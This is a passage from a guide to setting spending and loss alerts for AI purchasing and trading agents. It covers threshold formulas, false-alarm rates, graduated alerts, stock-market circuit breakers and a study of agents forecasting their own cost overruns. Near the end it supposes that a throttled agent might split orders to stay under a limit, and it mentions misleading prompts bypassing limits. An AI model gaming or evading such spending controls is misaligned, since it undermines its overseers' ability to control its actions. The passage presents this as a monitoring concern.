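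Each outside record covers only some of the spending. Waxell, which sells a competing product, correctly points out that a tool that counts payments to model providers would have missed the DN42 agent's rented machines. An agent that buys supplies by card, rents computers and calls a language model leaves three records. The firm has to add them together without counting any payment twice, for example when the card pays the cloud bill.

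### Can an agent warn that it will overrun?

An agent may have information that a billing system lacks, such as how much of its task remains, so it might be able to warn of an overrun before the money is gone. Bai and colleagues tested this by asking eight models to inspect each software repair task and predict their token use before starting. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. All the models tended to underestimate their use.

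The predictions also cost money. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, but two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the repair. It may be better to predict the cost without asking the agent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the token cost of a new coding task.

An agent might judge better once it has started working. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B), each in four environments. In Sokoban, the models pushed boxes around a grid. In Search-R1, they answered questions by searching documents, and in SWE-bench they repaired real software. In Warehouse, a simulation based on a real electronics distributor's sales data, they ordered stock and managed cash for about five months.

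The researchers first recorded each model attempting the tasks without a budget limit. Each model made 128 attempts in each environment, except SWE-bench, where it made 64. They then replayed each history up to a given turn, told the same model how much it had used so far, and asked whether it could still finish within a set budget. The model had to answer "impossible" or give a range for the tokens or other resources it still needed. Asking afterwards kept the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

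In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On attempts that succeeded, the predicted range contained the true figure at most about half the time, and often less than a quarter. A model's success at the tasks correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with its ability to predict whether it would finish.

Warnings of failure also came late. On attempts that eventually failed, models that had used 60% of the budget still predicted more than 70% of the time that they could finish. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the attempt.

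Even so, acting on the warnings would have saved money. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each attempt at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed attempts, depending on the model, and reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings would have been largest for GPT-5.2, which also gave the most false warnings.

Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of the work. Suppose a firm makes 100 attempts at $10 each and 40 fail, wasting $400. At the worse end of both ranges, stopping early saves $112 but loses about four tasks that would have succeeded. That is worthwhile only if a completed task is worth less than about $27, ignoring the small amount saved on those four. An alert has an advantage over an automatic stop here because the overseer can look at the work and let the agent continue.

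The savings ranged from 42% to 91% in Warehouse and from 7% to 51% in SWE-bench, while three of the five models saved nothing in Search-R1, where attempts were short. The Warehouse result is the hardest to apply elsewhere, because its targets and budgets were set so that exactly half the attempts would fail. If failures are rarer in real use, a larger share of the warnings will be false.

In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues also compared the models' estimates with a simple projection from average spending so far, much like the month-end calculation above. The models usually predicted their storage needs better than the projection did, but the projection was often about as good for money. A firm that only wants a cost forecast may therefore gain little by asking the agent.

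Training might improve the warnings. Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly judged whether it could finish a Sokoban puzzle only 25.5% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since the test had equal numbers of each answer. After training on examples, the model was right about 90% of the time. Its cost estimates improved less, and even after further training, only 47% of its ranges contained the true figure. In separate tests, models trained in one environment kept 17% to 36% of their score in another, so a firm would probably have to train an agent on its own kind of work.

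The study supports investigating when an agent gives a warning, but not assuming that all is well when it gives none. It also doesn't support letting an agent keep its own accounts, because the researchers supplied the usage figures and tested only the forecast. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and more might have helped. The agents were also trying to finish a defined task. An agent that pays the same invoice twice may well finish its task on time and within budget, and so have nothing to warn about.

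## Setting the alert level

A low threshold warns the overseer early, but ordinary spending and market movements often trigger it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but more money has been spent or lost by the time the alert arrives. Engineers who run large websites face the same trade-off. Google's *How to alert on SLOs*, a guide to monitoring reliability targets, says that no alert can always be right while also catching every problem and arriving instantly.

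A firm can calculate an upper and a lower limit for the threshold. It has to be far enough below the cap that the overseer has time to act before the agent reaches the cap, and high enough that normal variation doesn't set off the alert. The threshold belongs between these limits, though sometimes there is no gap between them.

### Working back from the cap

The threshold has to leave room for what a fault spends while the figures are on their way and the overseer is responding:

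threshold = cap − fault burn rate × (data delay + response time)

The earlier fault costs $300 an hour. If figures arrive 8 hours late, as they can with AWS, and the office manager takes 2 hours to read the alert and stop the purchasing agent, the fault costs $3,000 in those ten hours. The threshold can therefore be no higher than $7,500 − $3,000 = $4,500. The formula ignores the agent's normal spending, which would add only about $83 in ten hours.

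In a normal month, the agent's spending passes $4,500 around day 23, so the office manager would get this alert every month and learn nothing from it. The alert also wouldn't signal a fault that began in the last week of the month, because spending would already be over the threshold.

A normal month ends at about $6,000, with a standard deviation of $40 × √30, or about $219. To avoid alerts in nearly all normal months, the threshold should be at least three standard deviations above $6,000, or about $6,657. That is more than $2,000 above the upper limit of $4,500, so no monthly threshold works with data this old.

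Faster data would allow a higher threshold. Anthropic says that usage and cost figures for its models typically appear within 5 minutes of a request. If the purchasing agent's figures came that quickly, the faulty agent would spend $625 before the office manager stopped it, and the threshold could rise to $6,875. That is about four standard deviations above a normal month's spending, and the agent would reach it by chance alone in roughly 3 months out of 100,000.

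Whether an alert can arrive in time depends on which figures it uses. Datadog, a monitoring service that can import Anthropic's data, shows token usage within about 10 minutes but costs only after 24 to 48 hours. With a 24-hour delay and a 2-hour response, the $300-an-hour fault would cost $7,800, more than the entire cap. The formula then gives a negative threshold, so no alert based on those figures could arrive in time. In *Charges exceed budget notifications by multiples*, an AWS customer describes getting the first budget notice when the bill was already several times the budget.

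The response time needs the same scrutiny. If the office manager is asleep and takes 8 hours to respond, the threshold would have to be $5,100 even if the data were instant, and normal spending passes that amount on the 26th of the month. The firm should set the threshold using the slowest response time it expects, or have someone else respond to alerts at night.

Even with fast data, the monthly alert can come too late to prevent most of the loss. If the fault starts on the morning of the 3rd, when the agent has spent $400, spending takes more than 21 hours to reach $6,875. The office manager then stops the agent just as it reaches the cap, which would have blocked it anyway, and by then the firm has lost almost the whole month's budget.

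An alert on burn rate avoids this because it works the same way on the 3rd of the month as on the 27th. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends, as a starting point, calling an engineer when a service uses 2% of its monthly allowance of errors in one hour. For the purchasing agent's $7,500, that is $150 in an hour. The fault passes $150 after half an hour. If the data is 5 minutes old and the response takes 2 hours, the total loss is $775, or $3,150 if the data is 8 hours old. Google's percentages are based on failed requests, not dollars, so a firm should expect to adjust them.

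The alert rate still has to be low enough to catch slower problems. Google shows that an alert set at 5% of the monthly allowance in an hour can miss a problem just below that rate, even though the problem would use up the allowance in 20.5 hours. For the purchasing agent, 5% is $375 an hour, so the $300-an-hour fault would never trigger the alert and would reach the cap in about a day. This is one reason to use several thresholds together, which the next section covers.

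Burn-rate alerts also work poorly when there is little activity to measure. Google gives the example of a service that receives ten requests an hour, where a single failure produces a 10% failure rate for that hour. Similarly, one $160 order of printer supplies by the purchasing agent would set off the hourly alert. The office manager may accept a few such alerts a month. But if the purchasing agent's figures arrive 8 hours late, the firm should look for a way to get them sooner or add a burn-rate alert before working further on the monthly number.

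### Working from normal variation

An investment account can lose a lot by chance, so the portfolio manager needs to know how often a healthy account would reach a given loss. For the trading agent, that frequency depends on the daily standard deviation (σ, here 1%), the number of trading days (T) and the loss that triggers the alert (b).

Over 63 trading days, about a quarter of a year, the standard deviation of the account's total change is σ√T = 1% × √63, or about 7.9%. The chance that the account ends the quarter at least 10% below its starting value is Φ(−10/7.9), or about 10%. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below a point z standard deviations from the average. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(−1) is about 0.16 and Φ(−2) is about 0.02.

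But the alert goes off if the account touches the 10% loss at any time, even if it recovers later. Once the account is down exactly 10%, it is as likely to finish the quarter above that level as below it. So for every quarter that ends below the level, there is on average another in which the account touched it and recovered. The chance of touching it is therefore double:

chance of touching a loss of b = 2 × Φ(−b / (σ√T))

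The table compares a healthy account with one that has a fault. The fault makes the agent trade too often, which costs an extra $200 a day, or 0.2% of the starting value. The last column comes from a longer version of the formula that accounts for a steady loss.

| Alert at a loss of | Healthy account reaches it within a quarter | Faulty account reaches it within a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 93% |
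| 10% | 21% | 75% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 24% |

None of these thresholds works well for catching the fault. At 5%, the alert goes off in more than half of healthy quarters. At 20%, it almost never gives a false alarm but misses about three in four faults. An alert on daily trading costs would catch this fault within a day or two. The client may still want to hear about a 10% loss whatever caused it, in which case the firm can use the 21% figure to estimate how often it will have to report one.

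The formula measures losses from the starting value. A drawdown alert goes off more often because it measures losses from the account's highest value so far. Under the same assumptions, a healthy account has about a 42% chance of a 10% drawdown within the quarter.

The formula also assumes that the program checks the account continuously. A program that checks only closing values will miss falls that reverse during the day. *A Continuity Correction for Discrete Barrier Options* (Broadie, Glasserman and Kou, 1997) covers contracts that depend on whether a price touches a set level. It shows that checking at intervals has almost the same effect as moving the level further away by a factor of exp(0.5826 × σ × √Δt), where Δt is the time between checks. For the trading agent with daily checks, the level moves by about 0.6 percentage points. This minor correction lowers the chance of a 5% alert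 from 53% to 48%, and the chance of a 10% alert from 21% to 18%.

The other assumptions matter more. The calculation treats each day's return as an independent draw from the same bell curve. In real markets, turbulent days tend to cluster, and very large falls are more common than a bell curve predicts. If the daily standard deviation rose to 1.5% for a quarter, the chance of reaching a 20% loss would rise from 1.2% to about 9%. An expected gain would lower the chance, but few owners can count on one. The portfolio manager should repeat the calculation with the standard deviation from a bad period before relying on a figure as low as 1.2%.

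### When faults are rare

If faults are rare enough, most alerts will be false alarms, even when the alert seems accurate. Suppose an agent has a fault on one day in 1,000, and an alert catches 95% of faults but also goes off on 1% of normal days. In 100,000 days of operation, added up across agents, there are 100 faults, and the alert catches 95 of them. It also goes off on 999 of the 99,900 normal days. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, point to a real fault.

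The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If p is the chance of a fault on a given day, h the share of faults caught and f the share of normal days with a false alarm, then:

precision = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

If the firm cuts false alarms to 0.1% of normal days, precision rises to about 49%. Catching more faults raises precision much less. With a 1% false-alarm rate, precision would be about 9% even if the alert caught every fault.

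*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about intrusion detection software. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged only one innocent record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. If it flagged one innocent record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion holds for any similar proportions.

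Nobody has a good estimate of p for spending agents, and Khan's catalogue can't supply one. With a 1% false-alarm rate, precision is about 49% if one day in 100 has a fault but only about 1% if one day in 10,000 does. A firm has to start with a guess and replace it with an estimate from its own records.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the program checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the program checks once a day, the overseer gets three or four false alarms a year. If it checks hourly and the checks are independent, the overseer gets at least one false alarm on 21% of days. A firm with 100 agents would get about one a day even with daily checks. So before choosing a threshold, the designer should convert the per-check rate into false alarms per overseer per week.

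### Weighing a missed fault against a false alarm

Even a precision of 9% may be acceptable if checking an alert takes little work and missing a fault is expensive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people pick out faint sights and sounds, offers a rule for this choice. As Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains, the rule compares the evidence with the odds and the stakes. For an agent's overseer, an alert is worth sending when:

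likelihood ratio ≥ (chance of no fault / chance of a fault) × (cost of a false alarm / saving from catching a fault)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed spending if there is a fault, divided by its probability if there isn't. Suppose the chance of a fault is 1 in 1,000, a false alarm takes $10 of the office manager's time, and catching the fault saves $1,000. The right-hand side is then 999 × 10 / 1,000, or about 10, so the office manager should get an alert once the likelihood ratio reaches about 10. The chance of a fault at that point is only about 1%, but that is enough because the possible saving is 100 times the cost of checking.

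To turn this into dollars, the designer needs to know how far a fault moves the spending. If normal and faulty spending both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and d is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, the best threshold is

d/2 + ln(required likelihood ratio)/d

standard deviations above the normal average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Take the purchasing agent's drift from $200 to $240 a day. For a single day, d is 1, and the threshold comes out at 2.8 standard deviations, or $312. On any given day, this alert would catch less than 4% of faults. For a ten-day total, d is about 3.2, and with the same odds and costs the threshold is $2,292. That alert catches about 80% of faults and goes off wrongly in about 1% of normal ten-day periods.

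Only about 7% of the ten-day alerts would be real, but by these figures the office manager should still want them. However, the $10 cost of a false alarm covers only the minutes spent checking it. False alarms may also make an overseer slower to respond to the next alert, as the section on alert fatigue discusses. If that raises the cost of a false alarm to $100, the best threshold rises to $2,384, which catches 55% of faults, and nearly a third of the alerts are real.

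The assumption of equal standard deviations doesn't fit computing costs well. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that when a coding agent repeats a task, the spread of its costs grows almost in proportion to the average cost. A threshold for such costs should therefore be a multiple of the usual cost. The typical geometric standard deviation was 1.34, so about two thirds of runs cost between the usual amount divided by 1.34 and the usual amount multiplied by 1.34. A threshold set two standard deviations above the usual cost is about 1.8 times that cost (1.34 × 1.34), and one set three above is about 2.4 times. These figures apply to repeats of one task, and an agent that does varied work will need wider limits.

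Calculating the threshold is worthwhile because people are poor at setting thresholds by judgement. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to set the threshold of a warning signal for faulty products. The students knew the share of faulty products (15% or 85%) and how many points they would lose for each kind of mistake (50 or 120). When false alarms became the mistake that lost more points, the best threshold moved by 1.7 on the experiment's scale, but the students moved theirs by less than 0.5 on average.

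The students adjusted better to the fault rate, especially if the screen showed how likely each signal was to be correct at a given threshold. Students who saw these figures lost an average of 8.67 points per product, compared with 11.75 for those who didn't. The stakes were small, and faults were far more common than they would be for most agents. Landy notes, however, that people choose especially badly when one of the two possibilities is rare. So a settings page should show the expected precision beside each threshold. The figures did little to help the students weigh costs properly, so the firm should calculate how costs affect the threshold.

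### Alerts at two and three standard deviations

Many firms won't know the fault rates and costs needed for a full calculation, so AWS's simpler rule may be more practical. AWS advises firms to collect two to four weeks of data on an agent, then set a warning at two standard deviations from normal and a critical alert at three. For the purchasing agent's daily spending, the two thresholds would be $280 and $320.

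If spending follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of normal readings are more than two standard deviations above average and 0.13% more than three. With one reading a day, the office manager would get a false warning about every six weeks and a false critical alert about every two years. With hourly readings, false warnings would come every two days and false critical alerts every month. The rule can also miss slow faults. When the purchasing agent overspends, averaging $240 a day, it passes $280 on only about one day in six.

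A few weeks of data give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. After two weeks of daily readings, the estimate is typically off by about a fifth. If the firm estimates the purchasing agent's standard deviation at $32 when it is really $40, it will set the critical alert at $296 and get six times as many false alarms as it expects. AWS warns that detectors with too little history cause false alarms that make people lose confidence in the whole system.

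AWS also suggests initial alert levels for particular faults: five times the average tokens per session, three times the usual rate of calls to other software, and twice the historical average cost when several agents work together. These multiples are easier to apply than standard deviations when costs are skewed. But AWS gives no false-alarm rates for them, and a session that uses five times the average tokens may just be a large job.

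Software can also set the limits. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* describes a tool that calculates a band of expected values from up to two weeks of data, accounting for hourly, daily and weekly patterns. The band extends two standard deviations by default, and the firm can change that number. This suits an agent that is busy on weekdays and idle on Sundays, because a fixed threshold that works on weekdays would be too high at the weekend. Two weeks is too short to reveal a monthly pattern, though, so renewals that fall on the 1st could cause an alert every month.

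A band that moves with recent data can also shift until a fault falls inside it. If the purchasing agent spends $240 a day for two weeks and the tool retrains on those weeks, $240 becomes the new average. The tool lets users exclude unusual periods from training, but this helps only if someone has noticed them. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* places automatic updating of thresholds at the highest of its five maturity levels, but a fixed threshold that a person reviews every few months is a sensible addition.

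### Testing a threshold on past records

The firm can check most of these assumptions before the alert goes live by replaying old records. For each past day, a program works out whether the proposed threshold would have triggered an alert. It must use only the data that would have been available at the time, allowing for the delay. Someone then reviews each alert and decides whether it pointed to a real fault.

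Suppose the firm replays 180 days of the purchasing agent's spending with a threshold of $280. If the spending follows a bell curve, there should be about four false alarms. Fifteen false alarms would suggest that large purchases are more common than the standard deviation implies, and that the firm should raise the threshold or leave planned purchases out of the total.

The records may contain no faults, so the firm should add simulated ones. It can add $300 an hour to the recorded spending from a randomly chosen moment, apply the data delay and response time, and calculate how much the fault would have cost by the time the office manager stopped it. The faults should start at different times, including nights and weekends, and some should waste money slowly. This tests the alert only against faults that someone has thought of.

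A firm that tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best will probably pick one that suits the quirks of those 180 days. Choosing the threshold on the first four months and testing it on the last two is safer. Axelsson raised a related objection to a study that reported low false-alarm rates for intrusion detectors. The developers had already worked with data very similar to the test data, so the test was weak evidence of how the detectors would handle anything new.

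One agent's records are rarely long enough to confirm a very low false-alarm rate. An alert that goes off wrongly on 1% of normal days has a 16% chance of producing no false alarms in 180 days. A replay with no false alarms therefore can't reliably distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.1% rate. In the earlier example, that difference changed the alert's precision from 9% to 49%. A firm with 100 similar agents can collect 3,000 agent-days of records in a month, and would expect 30 false alarms at the 1% rate and 3 at the 0.1% rate. Pooling records works less well if the agents share suppliers or software, because one price rise could then set off many alerts on the same day.

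Investment records contain even fewer independent examples, since six months covers only two quarters. The portfolio manager can supplement them with older market prices, particularly from crises, and calculate what the agent's current holdings would have lost. This calculation leaves out how the agent would have traded during the crisis, which may matter most.

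## Choosing between one alarm and several

A firm that wants both early warning and few false alarms can use graduated alerts, which are several thresholds in order of severity, each with its own response. The alternative is to set a single threshold and make sure somebody always acts when it is crossed.

### The case for one alarm

With a single alert, the office manager doesn't have to judge how serious each message is. The response is always to open the purchase records and stop the purchasing agent if something is wrong. With four levels, most messages will be the mildest kind, because spending passes low thresholds more often than high ones. An office manager who has dismissed a dozen mild messages may well dismiss a serious one that looks similar.

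Some practitioners think only the level at which work stops really matters. In *Your Agent Needs an Allowance*, shyanming calls an alert at 80% of a budget "a courtesy". In the system shyanming describes, reaching 100% blocks new work and cancels queued jobs, but jobs already running can finish because killing them would waste the money already spent. The system had been in use for only a week, so there was no record yet of how well it worked.

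Even so, a warning that somebody reads can save money that a cap alone would not. Suppose the purchasing agent wastes $300 an hour and its figures are up to date. An alert at 80% of the $7,500 cap goes out at $6,000. If the office manager stops the agent two hours later, the firm keeps $900 that the agent would otherwise have spent.

### The case for several

Graduated alerts can give early notice of a possible problem without treating it as an emergency. Chedal, in *The Cost Circuit Breaker*, describes nine agents that together normally cost $15 to $20 a day. Every half hour, a program adds up their spending over the past 24 hours. It sends a warning at $50 and a critical alert at $100. The warning threshold is above $40 because spending can legitimately reach that amount on busy days.

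In Chedal's example, failed writing jobs and their retries coincide with several legitimate jobs. Spending reaches $55 at 9:00, which triggers the warning, and $103 at 10:30, which triggers the critical alert. The warning gives the overseer 90 more minutes to act and could save up to $48. A single alert at $50 would have given the same notice. The second alert helps an overseer who saw the first, assumed it was a busy morning and went back to work.

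Neither alert stops anything automatically. Chedal prefers to have a person choose which agent to pause, because stopping all nine would interrupt healthy work and leave some articles half-published. This depends on someone being available, and by Chedal's account, a failure at 2 a.m. on a Saturday can continue for 14 hours before anyone checks a phone. At the example's rate of $32 an hour, that would cost almost $450, however many warnings the program sent. The two alerts would be safer with an automatic spending cap set above them.

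### Experiments with graded alarms

Psychologists in Berlin compared single and graded alarms in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals. Meanwhile, an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, 30% of which were faulty. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether to repair each container.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three alarm systems in an experiment with 44 students (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*). Each system sent 68 alerts per 100 containers, but two divided the alerts by how likely a fault was. The table shows how often participants responded to each type.

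| System | Alert | Share pointing to a real fault | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of alert | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two types | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three types | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Participants with graded alerts made fewer unnecessary repairs, but they did not miss significantly fewer faults. Those with three types of alert made the fewest wrong decisions overall.

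Since participants ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, a single alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this with 60 students by adding a system that sent alarms only at the amber level or above. About 69% of its alarms were real. Participants using it missed fewer faults than any other group, even though the system itself missed more. They trusted its alarms and acted on them, whereas participants with the low single threshold ignored many of theirs. Using three types of alert worked better than the low single threshold but not as well as the high one. A firm whose overseer ignores many alerts should therefore try a higher threshold before adding more levels.

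Overseers can usually look at the records before acting, unlike the participants in these two experiments. In an earlier experiment with 60 people, Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, let half of them check a container's data first. Of those who could check, people with a single alarm checked 92% of its alerts, while people with graded alerts checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms. The two groups made about equally few mistakes, but the people with graded alerts completed more of their other work. For overseers who can check, the main benefit of graded alerts may be saving time.

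These results may not fully apply to spending alerts. Spending faults are probably far rarer than 30%, and each container got only one alert, whereas an agent's spending can keep rising through several thresholds. With a high threshold, the alert would then come late instead of not at all. Zirk and colleagues make a similar point about patients whose condition worsens over time.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe studied alerts that were closer to spending thresholds. Student pilots received alerts based on the distance to other aircraft, and the number of alert levels varied. Zirk and colleagues list this study among the few that found no benefit from graded alerts.

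### Steps at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap

A simple way to set several alerts is to use percentages of a budget. For the purchasing agent, 50% of the $7,500 cap is $3,750, which normal spending passes around day 19. In about nine months out of ten, the alert arrives on day 18, 19 or 20. The 80% alert, at $6,000, goes off in about half of normal months, usually in the last day or two. Because normal spending can set off both alerts, the office manager learns little from either beyond the date.

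A fault makes these alerts arrive earlier, but the office manager has to notice that they are early. It is better to compare spending with the amount expected by that day:

threshold on day d = $200 × d + 3 × $40 × √d

The first part is the normal total, and the second adds three standard deviations. The threshold is $808 on day 3, $2,379 on day 10 and $6,657 on day 30. With daily checks, this threshold would give a false alarm in about 1% of normal months. The table compares it with the percentage steps in a normal month and under two faults from earlier sections.

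| Alert | Normal month | $240 a day from the 1st | Extra $1,000 on the 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cap | Day 19 | Day 16 | Day 14 |
| 80% of cap | Day 30, or not at all | Day 25 | Day 25 |
| 100% of cap | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Three standard deviations above expected total | Rarely | About day 9 | Day 3 |

When the agent's spending drifts to $240 a day, it has overspent by about $360 on day 9, compared with $1,000 when the 80% alert arrives.

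The expected total has to include known irregular costs, such as annual renewals. If the office manager approves the $2,400 design licence, the program should add it to the expected total too. Otherwise spending will stay above the threshold for the rest of the month, and the office manager may not notice a new fault.

An 80% alert is still useful for planning. If it arrives on the 20th because the firm has hired more people, the office manager has time to raise the cap before it blocks purchases.

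### Steps for the trading agent

For the trading agent, a single alert at a 10% loss would send about one message every five healthy quarters. Alerts at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% would together send about four in the same period. These figures assume that the baseline resets each quarter and that each step sends at most one message per quarter. The next section covers repeated crossings of the same step.

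The 5% step would trigger about two thirds of the messages. It gives earlier notice of the overtrading fault, which costs $200 a day. On average, the account would take 25 trading days to fall from a 5% loss to a 10% loss, so a portfolio manager who fixed the fault at 5% rather than at 10% would save about $5,000. But a 5% loss is weak evidence of a fault, because the faulty account is only 1.8 times as likely as a healthy one to reach it within a quarter.

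Alerts at the higher steps are rarer and give stronger evidence of a fault. The faulty account is about 8 times as likely as a healthy one to reach a 15% loss, and 20 times as likely to reach 20%. Together, these two steps would send a healthy account's manager about one message every three and a half years. They also give the manager a reason to look again if the 10% loss seemed like bad luck.

A sensible compromise is to record a 5% loss in the regular report and send messages only at 10%, 15% and 20%. The portfolio manager would then receive about 0.3 messages per healthy quarter. European investor law uses 10% steps for some reports to clients, as the section on reporting losses explains.

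### Giving each step its own response

Extra alert levels are worthwhile only if each one changes the response. If the office manager would open the same records after every alert, three of the four levels just add messages. The next table gives example responses for the two agents. The purchasing agent's levels use different measures because a slow drift and a fast loop call for different responses.

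| Response | Purchasing agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Record it for the next review | Total is two standard deviations above expected | 5% loss |
| Notify the overseer | Total is three standard deviations above expected | 10% loss |
| Slow down and notify | $150 spent in an hour | 15% loss: halve the size of new positions |
| Pause and notify | $7,500 cap | 20% loss: open no new positions |

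Slowing the agent's spending gives the overseer more time to respond. Suppose the $300-an-hour fault starts at night, the figures are up to date, and the office manager takes 8 hours to respond. The fault costs $150 in its first half hour and another $2,400 before the office manager stops it. If software limits the agent to $30 an hour after the first $150, the fault costs only another $240. The agent's usual $8.33 an hour fits within that limit, but a $160 order of printer supplies would have to wait more than five hours.

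AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing agents as they approach their budgets and reserves automatic cutoffs for individual sessions that are out of control. Slowing a busy agent lets it continue any useful work, while a stuck agent can be stopped because it would gain nothing from continuing.

AWS also recommends separate limits for each cycle of an agent's work, each task and each day. The limit per cycle catches a runaway loop, while the daily limit catches high spending spread over many tasks. Software should check these limits before each request, and it should run outside the agent so that a misleading prompt can't bypass them. AWS doesn't say how much to slow an agent or how close to the budget to start, so a firm has to test both on its own records.

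Slowing works less well for investments, because it doesn't affect the shares the trading agent already holds. It does reduce trading costs, and smaller new positions limit further losses. Sales that reduce the agent's exposure should be exempt, because slowing them could trap the agent in a losing position.

### Market-wide trading halts

US stock exchanges can halt trading at each of three levels of decline in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. Each level is a set percentage fall from the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) says the halts are for severe falls that may exhaust market liquidity, meaning there may be too few willing buyers for trading to continue normally.

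Nasdaq lists the market-wide circuit breaker levels as 7%, 13% and 20%. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* announced an industry test of the first two levels for April 2026.

The levels have changed several times. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), in which the US markets regulator made the current system permanent, describes the earlier versions. In 1988, exchanges set the halts at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12% and 19%. By 1996, share prices had risen so much that the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%. Exchanges raised the levels to 350 and 550 points, but the market hit both on one day in October 1997, when they were about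 4.5% and 7%. The industry thought falls of that size did not justify stopping trading, and exchanges switched to percentages. Similarly, if a firm sets a $10,000 loss alert on a $100,000 account and the account grows to $200,000, the alert will go off at a 5% loss instead of 10%.

Since 2012, the market has reached the first level on four days: 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Each time, the index fell further after trading resumed, but the fall never reached 13%. The largest was 12.18%, on 16 March. On all four days, NYSE saw that a halt was likely and opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the halt began. The people on the call needed these early warnings because they had to coordinate the halt and the reopening.

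Critics worry that traders rush to sell before a halt stops them, which would make the fall worse. Economists call this the magnet effect. In 2016, a group of SEC advisers suggested raising the first halt level to 10%, citing evidence that selling in Chinese markets increased as prices approached a 7% limit. MIT Sloan describes a theoretical model in which the mere existence of a halt generally lowers prices.

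The evidence from March 2020 is mixed. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by exchanges and industry advisers, found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and argued that the index settled at levels that had little to do with either threshold. Those levels don't rule out a rush to sell just before 7%. Researchers at WFE, a trade body for exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, but the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold. Bad news could have caused the same pattern, and four halts in ten days are too few to settle the question.

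It is also unclear whether the halts calmed the market. Prices moved less sharply afterwards, but the SEC noted that this usually happens as the trading day goes on. Three of the four halts came at the start of the day, so there was little earlier trading to compare with.

If the purchasing agent knows that software will slow it after $150 in an hour, it might also split a large order or buy early. It has less reason to do this than a trader, because it isn't trying to sell before others do. The firm can check whether spending stops just short of $150 in an unusual number of hours.

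## Interpreting repeated crossings

Suppose the trading agent's log shows three loss alerts since January. If each entry records only that the account passed a loss threshold, at least three different histories could have produced these alerts.

| What happened | Client's loss on $100,000 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The account hovered around a 10% loss and passed it three times | About $10,000 | One loss, which has neither grown nor gone away |
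| The account fell through 10%, 15% and 20% in turn | $20,000 | A worsening loss, with less time left to act |
| The account lost 10% in each of three quarters, and the baseline was reset each time | $27,100 | Repeated bad luck or a lasting fault |

To tell these apart, the portfolio manager needs to know which threshold the account passed, which baseline was used, and how far the account recovered between crossings. European regulators have also had to decide how repeated crossings count in reports to clients, as the section on reporting losses explains.

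### Re-arm levels

An account that hovers around a threshold can produce many alerts about a single loss. If the trading agent's account is down exactly 10%, ordinary fluctuations will keep taking the loss past 10%. Over the next 20 trading days, a program that checks once a day would send about one more alert on average, one that checks hourly would send about three, and one that checks every minute would send about 28.

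A re-arm level prevents most of these repeats. With an alert at a 10% loss and a re-arm level of 8%, the program works like this:

1. When the loss reaches 10%, the program sends an alert and switches that alert off.
2. If the loss shrinks to 9% and grows to 10% again, the program sends nothing.
3. Once the loss has shrunk to 8%, the program switches the alert back on, and the next 10% loss triggers a new message.

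Over the same 20 days, the portfolio manager would now get fewer than 0.5 further alerts on average, however often the program checks. The gap has to be wide compared with normal variation, and here it is two percentage points, or twice the daily standard deviation. A re-arm level of 9.5% would still allow about three further alerts if the program checked continuously.

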